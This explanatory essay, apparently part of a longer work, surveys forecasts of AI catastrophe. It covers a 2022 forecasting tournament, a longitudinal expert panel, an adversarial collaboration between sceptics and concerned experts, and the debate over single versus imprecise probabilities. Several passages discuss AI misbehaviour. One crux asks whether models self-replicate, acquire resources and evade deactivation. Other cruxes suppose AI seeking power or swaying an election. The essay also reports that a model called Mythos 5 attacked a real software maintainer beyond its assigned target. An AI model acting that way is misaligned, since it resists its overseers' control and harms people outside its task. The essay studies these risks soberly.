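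The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the financial incentives. If both sides had weighed the evidence carefully, four months of sharing their reasons should have brought them closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassment receded. Forecasters would soon be embarrassed by a bad forecast for 2024, but probably never by one for 2100. Consistent with this explanation, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

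The same pattern would appear if those people were reasoning well. Someone who thinks AI will cause trouble only once it can take over should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. The explanation also applies to the sceptics, who had no more feedback on their 0.38% estimate than the experts had on their 3%.

Participants who rated the risk from AI as high tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear war as high too. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile civilisation is, and arguing about AI would do little to resolve that. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42%, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters,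 and suspected that the tournament attracted experts who were open to strange ideas.

Some participants gave more practical reasons. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, but replies often came more than a week later, when the participant had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to talk to people directly, and said they had never both learned something and changed their mind in a comment thread. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the institute's later attempt at a closer exchange, with 22 people.

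Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organisers also measured how well each participant predicted the other participants' forecasts, on the theory that people who understand others' views may be better judges in general. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. This gives some reason to doubt the most worried participants' judgment of people, but much less reason to doubt their judgment of AI, because someone who has correctly spotted a danger that others miss might easily assume that others have seen it too.

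### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. These covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gave the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three are scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

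| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio favouring the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results are close to a single result, because a general speed-up in AI would raise all of them together. Counting them as one observation with a likelihood ratio between 2 and 4 would take someone who began with no preference between the two groups to between 67% and 80% confidence in the experts. Treating them as independent and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would take the same person to 98%.

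The experts lost this advantage on questions about green technology. Both groups expected it to advance faster than it did, but the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce.

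Members of the public did much worse, but two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as individual participants. The median of all the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change also does well on questions about existential catastrophe as long as none has occurred.

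### Why the scores do not pick a winner

The institute sorted participants into four equal groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates were all close to zero, so these results don't give us a reason to trust the sceptics' low probabilities of catastrophe over the worried participants' high ones, or the reverse. Keeping only the most accurate quarter of participants would leave much the same range of estimates.

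The scores so far give no reason to prefer one side's estimate of the risk, but they don't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range questions. The participants were about equally good, which makes any effect of skill hard to see. Luck also affects a score based on 38 questions, and with at most 169 people a weak true correlation could easily look like none.

A larger problem is that the forecasters most and least concerned about AI expected much the same near future. The tournament's organisers compared their forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators and found surprisingly high agreement, so scoring those forecasts can do little to distinguish the two groups. If a worried forecaster gives some result a 12% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, its occurrence would shift the odds towards the worried forecaster's view by a factor of only 1.2, and its absence would barely shift them at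 all.

The experts did better on the AI questions and also gave higher estimates of the risk. But, as with Epoch AI's forecasters, accurate forecasts of AI's progress don't show whether anyone's estimate of the risk is right.

The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% probability and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1. Even a yes would mostly be evidence about how fast AI advances, rather than how hard it is to align.

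The same problem now arises with AI forecasters. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) then reported four leading models' probabilities that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100. Their median was 12.3%, nearly six times the superforecasters' 2.13% in 2022. Four years of AI progress may explain some of the difference, but similar skill on ordinary questions hasn't produced similar answers to this one. The four models also disagreed with one another, giving probabilities from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050.

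### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single tournament records what people thought at one moment. In June 2025 the institute began surveying the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Narayanan, who had argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, is a co-author. Most of the panel's early questions were about things people will be able to check, such as how much electricity AI uses.

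Early results suggest that the panel underestimated what AI could do. In the first waves, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, and members of the public expected 50%. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He had published a case for AGI arriving by 2030, so he had some reason to welcome this conclusion, though the FrontierMath score doesn't depend on his view. He also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects yet on employment or economic output.

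The mistakes continued into 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that top human and AI forecasters that summer had given AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem within the year. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a subject on which methods that work elsewhere seem to break down.

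In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the panellists again rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-point scale that Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. Credit cards score 7 on it, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared the answers with those the same people had given about nine months earlier. The public's ratings barely changed, but the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between those two groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

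On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters expect AI to reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030. More superforecasters (70%) than experts (57.5%) expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. So people can agree about how powerful AI will become and still disagree about whether that will be good.

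### Whether the gap over catastrophe has closed

The ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a direct question about catastrophe. The definition was almost the same as in the 2022 tournament, with AI killing over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave the median expert's probabilities for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The overall figures, which don't assume either scenario, come from the institute's account of its AI forecasters.

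| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Overall | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The institute's summary does not include the superforecasters' probabilities for this outcome, so it can't be used to tell whether the 2022 gap has narrowed. It does include probabilities for a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put that at 70% and experts at 62%, so superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than experts about every kind of harm from AI. But an error in a power grid might cause that much harm, so expecting such an event is little evidence of expecting a tenth of humanity to die.

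The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in 2022 and 5% in 2026. If the superforecasters had stayed at 2.13%, the gap between the two groups would have shrunk from nearly sixfold to just over twofold. That wouldn't require any individual to have changed their mind, because the 2026 panel consisted of different experts. The institute chose them for prominence in fields such as computer science, economics and policy, while a large share of the 2022 experts had ties to effective altruism. The 2026 figures also can't be compared with the 3% and 0.38% from 2022, because those were for extinction.

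The two scenarios give a rough upper limit on how much of the 2022 disagreement came from expectations about speed. The experts' 2026 probability is five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. If every superforecaster in 2022 had been certain of slow progress, every expert had been certain of rapid progress, and both groups had reacted to speed as the 2026 experts do, the gap would have been fivefold, slightly less than the real one. Nobody was that certain, so a good part of the gap must have had other causes.

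In their written reasons, optimistic and pessimistic panellists both thought that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and companies get less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity. This resembles the dispute over whether misaligned systems will show their faults early, which forecasts of AI's abilities do not help resolve.

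### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first published results are not a sound basis for combining the two scenarios into one number. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But the survey question was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best description of the world.

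A predicted share of votes is not a probability. One forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and most of the rest the moderate one. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, though the first is sure that the rapid scenario will lose. After readers, including the blogger titotal, pointed this out, the institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Panellists also had no "none of these" option, so a scenario could win the vote without matching the world well.

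### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

The panel also measured how much of the uncertainty about AI lies in each person's own doubts and how much in their disagreement with one another. For questions about quantities, such as the share of work hours that will involve AI, each forecaster gave a range as well as a middle estimate. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance of the whole panel's forecasts splits exactly into two parts:

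total variance = average variance within each forecaster + variance of the forecasters' means

Suppose one forecaster expects AI to assist with 20% of work hours and another expects 40%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so each forecaster's variance is 100, and so is the average. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 30, so the variance between them is also 100. The total variance is 200, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14. Anyone who consulted only one of them would therefore get too narrow a range.

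Across the panel's questions of this kind, Murphy and colleagues found that forecasters' uncertainty about their own estimates accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were small and rarely significant, so profession explained little of the disagreement. If the two forecasters above had standard deviations of 2 points instead of 10, disagreement would account for 96% of the variance, and each forecaster would appear far more certain than their disagreement justified.

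The split is much less informative about rare events. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the variance of the outcome, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, is *p*(1 − *p*). If one person gives extinction from AI the superforecasters' 0.38% and another gives it the experts' 3%, the average variance within their forecasts is about 0.0164 and the variance between them is about 0.0002, so disagreement accounts for only about 1% of the total. But the second person thinks extinction is about eight times as likely as the first does, and would presumably pay far more to prevent it.

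## Structured exchange between sceptics and concerned experts

Forecasts can show how far people disagree about AI catastrophe, but not why. To look for the reasons, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI question one another for eight weeks in April and May 2023. In this kind of exchange, which psychologists call an adversarial collaboration, opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports the results.

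### Who took part and what changed

The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they gave AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then through a wider search among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

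Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, usually with a moderator. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions about events before 2030 whose answers would shift their estimates of the risk by 2100. Between calls they argued on an online forum. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them questioned AI risk specialists in three seminars. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

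The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition excludes futures in which AI holds power permanently while billions of people live on, some of which Carlsmith would have counted.

Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised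 their estimates and four lowered them.

In 2025 the researchers published two studies of this kind together in the journal *Risk Analysis*, according to the Wharton page of one of them, Philip Eyrikson Tetlock. Participants had incentives to take the other side's perspective, share their strongest arguments and propose cruxes. AI experts saw a greater threat than forecasters did, so the divide between the two groups does not depend on these 22 people alone.

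### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for concern. Eighty hours of structured exchange is a much stronger test of that idea than the short readings in Field's experiment, and the median sceptic's estimate changed by 0.02 percentage points.

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. For the sceptical side, both groups cited the number of things that must go wrong, the difficulty of killing everyone, and the mostly theoretical nature of the argument for danger. For the concerned side, both cited fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and developers' incentives to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence that poor engagement was not the main cause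 of the disagreement.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned case left out the argument the concerned participants had put first, that survival requires many things to go right. At least one sceptic had heard it, because a concerned participant made the point in a recorded call. The sceptics may have thought it weak. But it is the reverse of their own favourite argument, that extinction requires many steps, and anyone who takes the concerned argument seriously can't treat the sceptics' argument as decisive.

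The sceptics also did the extra reading and spent more than twice as many hours on the project, so it was a better test of whether the case for worry would persuade sceptics than of whether the sceptical case would persuade the concerned experts. The researchers had chosen sceptics who already gave good reasons for a low estimate, and such people are probably harder to persuade than sceptics who have barely thought about the subject.

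### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, finding out what happens should bring their views closer together. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the risk if it happened. The researchers then inferred how high each person would consider the risk if it didn't.

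They scored each crux in two ways. *Value of information* is how much one person expects to learn from the answer, measured as the expected improvement in their logarithmic score. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These numbers are coherent because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%. With logarithms to base 10, her expected penalty under this score is 0.2173 now and would be 0.2128 once she knew the answer. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would cut the penalty to zero, so the crux is worth about 2% as much as that knowledge.

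The concerned group's best questions did roughly that well. When the researchers instead took each person's own best question, the median question was about 5% as informative as an oracle for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

*Value of discrimination* is how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The best crux on this measure was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The table shows the forecasts of the pair for whom this question had its median value, identified by the aliases the researchers gave them.

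| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk by 2100 now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR says yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR says yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes would widen the gap between the two groups, and a no would narrow it. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two forecasts into a probability of about 22% for a yes, and reported that the expected gap falls by 1.2 points, or about 5%. Weighting the two gaps in the table by that 22% gives a fall of only about 1.0 points. The published figure seems to come from measuring the disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gave a fall of 5.35%, and then applying that percentage to the 22.7-point gap. Either way, more than nine-tenths of the disagreement would remain.

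Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of METR's answer one uses. Using Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap after the answer is still 22.7 points, because a coherent person can't expect to change their mind in a known direction. Using Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points, but only because the two disagree about what METR will find.

The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce the disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. An exception would be two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%, but agree that it is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree because one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%, so they would agree almost completely once they knew whether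 it had happened. The 22 participants, by contrast, would still disagree widely if METR said yes, with the median sceptic putting the risk at 1% and the median concerned participant at 25%.

Pairs of opponents also varied a good deal around the medians. The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, and learning the answer would be expected to remove 23% of the disagreement between one of those pairs, Flint and Riley. For many other pairs it would make no difference, and a few would end up further apart. Some concerned participants would be reassured by a yes answer, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

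### What each side wants to see

The cruxes that mattered to one group mostly did not change the other's views. Each figure below is a separate median, so the two risks in a cell may not average to the group's overall estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
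| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
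| AI deliberately sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |

The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research and signs of misalignment. The sceptics wanted to see demonstrated harm, or at least the means of causing it. For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants reasoned that if people they trust had changed their minds, something convincing must have happened, and doubt that this is simple deference.

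The row on a theoretical solution matters most for alignment difficulty. A solution would remove nearly all of the risk that the concerned group estimates, so for them the danger is mostly that alignment stays unsolved. It would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Either the sceptics don't trust the judges, whom the concerned side would choose, or their low estimate never depended on alignment being easy. Many of their arguments were about how hard it is to kill everyone and how slowly technology spreads, which suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. The more than hundredfold gap between the two groups' risk estimates therefore does not show that they disagree that much about how hard alignment is.

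Most of the questions stay open until 2030, but one appears to have resolved early. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. On any ordinary reading AI has now done so, since an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. By their own forecasts, this should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk. The concerned group put the risk at 20% if AI solved such problems and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics put it at 0.12% and 0.10%.

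Another of the sceptics' top questions, whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, is harder to judge. Power-seeking here includes hacking and manipulating people without instructions to do so. Mythos 5's attack on a real software maintainer comes close to that description, although AISI had told it to hack something else. A yes would also require the developer to try to disable or destroy the model because of what it did, and training a better-behaved successor would not obviously count. In its 2026 review of Anthropic's models, METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, which fits a no so far on the METR question.

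Disputes over wording may continue after the events have happened. One reader commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that they could not tell what would satisfy several of the definitions. The reader also said that one criterion for frontier models seemed much harder to meet than the others on its list, since it would take a team of human engineers.

The conditional forecasts were unstable. The researchers asked participants to consider two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk to 37%. When the researchers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants had often said that new policies would barely change their estimates, yet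 three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to reliably rank many cruxes above others.

Participants also considered a question with a longer deadline, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned gave this a median chance of 43% and the sceptics 2%, and the two groups' answers did not overlap. It was also the most informative question for the concerned, but participants disagreed about whether such growth would mean a higher or lower risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it would be lower, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that very powerful AI had arrived, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

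### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still need people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems.

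At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI could cause over the next thousand years, either by itself or through human misuse. These were human extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When at least one of these happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
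| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The totals of 40% and 30% are far closer than 20% and 0.12%, partly because the question was broad. For the years before 2100, the concerned group gave AI a 12% chance of deliberately causing extinction and the sceptics gave it 0.02%, but the sceptics gave a higher chance of a large fall in well-being through human misuse, at 4% against 2%. The two groups can therefore reach similar totals while worrying about different things, some of them unrelated to alignment.

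The timing still bears on alignment difficulty. People have many more chances to find and correct faults in weaker systems if AI gains power over several centuries than if it does so by 2045. Sceptics who expect a slow transition can think alignment is hard and still estimate a tiny risk for this century. Many of them did not find their own estimates comforting. One, under the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

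### How far to trust a long argument

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the disagreement reflected differences in outlook that went beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future rarely prove correct. The concerned experts started from what happened to other species after humans arrived, and were more willing to accept an argument with several steps. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that humanity would die out after hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned experts applied it to the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

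This is the least tested of the project's explanations. The researchers drew it from what participants wrote and said in calls, and did not measure anybody's general trust in long arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to calling this a difference in worldview before anyone knows whether the concerned participants reason this way about other subjects. If they do it only for AI, it could be special pleading. Another commenter thought the difference came from the positions themselves, because someone who expects the future to resemble the past can point to the past, while someone who expects a break with it has to explain why, which takes several steps.

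A third commenter accepted that and still thought it bad news for the concerned, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had not persuaded people with good forecasting records. The commenter also said that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history. That incentive is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the sceptics' records are for questions about the next year or two, and the researchers say there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technology well over many decades. The sceptics' case can also be described as a long argument, since it requires alignment research, regulation and early warnings all to work well enough.

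### What other exchanges have found

Participants in this kind of work commonly fail to convert their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, often that each side was right in some conditions. Nobody said the results had favoured the opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not changed enough.

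The 34% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because every respondent came from a finished or nearly finished project and was reporting on their own open-mindedness. Tetlock also helped to run the collaboration on AI. Counting even slight revisions, 15 of the 22 AI participants changed their estimates, a larger share than 34%, but many of them gave reasons other than their opponents' arguments. The share of people who update is therefore a poor guide to whether two sides are converging.

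Those scholars also had an experiment to run together, which the AI participants lacked. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a psychology dispute in which the two camps' confidence converged once jointly designed experiments produced results. In 2023 the AI participants could only agree on what to look for and wait until 2030, so their eight weeks of argument without new data were a weak test of whether evidence would move them.

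In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar diagnosis by a very different method. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI and find where opposing arguments first diverged. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments and judged that 82% truly conflicted. Claims about causes made up 40% of the points where these pairs diverged, compared with 29% of everything the speakers asserted. Forecasts made up 26%, compared with 11%. Value judgments made up 11%, compared with 17%, so the two sides argued about values less than one would expect from how often values came up.

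One of their examples contrasts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

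Koçak and colleagues think evidence and critical tests can narrow disagreements of this kind, but may not narrow disputes about values. That is encouraging for questions such as how gradually AI improves, but less so for whether people could recover from losing control, where a decisive observation might come too late. Their method also classifies every premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value, with no category for standards of proof. If sceptics and pessimists differ mainly in how far they trust long arguments, as Rosenberg and colleagues suspect, the analysis would record the claims they disagree on but miss the reason. It found that pessimists' arguments were only slightly longer, averaging 5.85 premises against 5.47 for optimists.

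## Single probabilities or ranges

Nearly every survey, tournament and debate about AI risk asks people for a single probability, such as 15%. Philosophers and economists have disagreed for a century about whether someone with little evidence should have one. Some hold that a rational person always has a single credence, however hard it is to find. Others think thin evidence justifies only an imprecise credence, which is a set or range of probabilities.

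### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't. He wanted to explain why firms make profits even though competition tends to eliminate them. He argued that profit must come from uncertainty, because firms can plan for measurable risks. In his terms, a car insurer faces risk, while the first developer of an AI system able to take over the world would face uncertainty.

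John Maynard Keynes went further in the same year. He thought that the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion often can't be given a number, and that people sometimes can't even rank two such degrees. Suppose someone is about to go for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. Keynes saw no reason to insist that rain was more likely than no rain, less likely, or equally likely, and thought the walker might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

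Keynes also discussed a lawsuit by a woman who had reached the last 50 in a beauty competition with 12 prizes before the organiser deprived her of her chance to win. On average, a finalist had about a one in four chance of a prize. But she had come first in her district, the organiser had his own taste in beauty, and nobody could say how much either fact should count. The jury still awarded her £100. Keynes thought the court had done rough justice by ignoring part of the evidence. Many people who put the risk from AI at 15% are probably ignoring part of the evidence too.

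Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, tested the idea of unmeasurable probabilities with two imaginary urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when they would win $100 for a red ball, and most also prefer it when the prize is for a black ball. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains both choices. The first choice implies that red has less than a 50% chance in that urn and the second implies that black does too, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

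In another version, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Adding yellow to each bet reverses their preference, although it improves both bets equally. This violates a principle of the leading theory of rational choice, which the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. When Ellsberg tested Savage with the urns, Savage made the choices his theory rules out and stood by them.

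These choices show what people do, which may not be what they ought to do. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, reports experiments suggesting that the behaviour is less common than its fame implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions another explanation, that people suspect anyone offering a bet on an unknown urn of having an advantage over them. Someone with ordinary probabilities could avoid the unknown urn for that reason.

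### The case for one number

The main argument for single numbers treats a credence as a betting price. Frank Ramsey proposed this in *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, after criticising Keynes's theory. On this account, a person's credence in a claim is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

Someone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can end up with a guaranteed loss. If they sell tickets on red and on black for 40 cents each, they take in 80 cents and have to pay out $1 whichever colour comes up. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. This shows that anyone who sets a single price for each bet must keep those prices consistent, but not that they need single prices. Someone who pays at most 40 cents for either ticket and charges at least 60 cents avoids the guaranteed loss, because a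 gambler who bought both would pay $1.20 to win $1.

A second argument is that people can't avoid acting as if they had a probability in mind. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if alignment is hard. In terms of expected cost, the measure is worthwhile if the chance that alignment is hard exceeds 10%. A government must either adopt the measure or not, so it has to act as if the chance is above 10% or below it. On this view, people who decline to state a probability still have one and are hiding it.

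But a single choice shows only which side of one line the chooser is on, not whether they had a preference or simply had to pick something. The encyclopedia article distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided. A $100 bonus for one of two jobs would settle the choice for someone indifferent between them, but someone who can't compare teaching with playing in an orchestra would still be undecided.

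The same is true of the choices between a claim and a die in the questionnaire for Carlsmith's reviewers. A person might clearly prefer the claim to a 1-in-1,000 chance and clearly prefer a 9-in-10 chance to the claim, but have no settled preference for many of the probabilities in between. Defenders of imprecise credences use "range" to mean those probabilities.

### Elga's two bets

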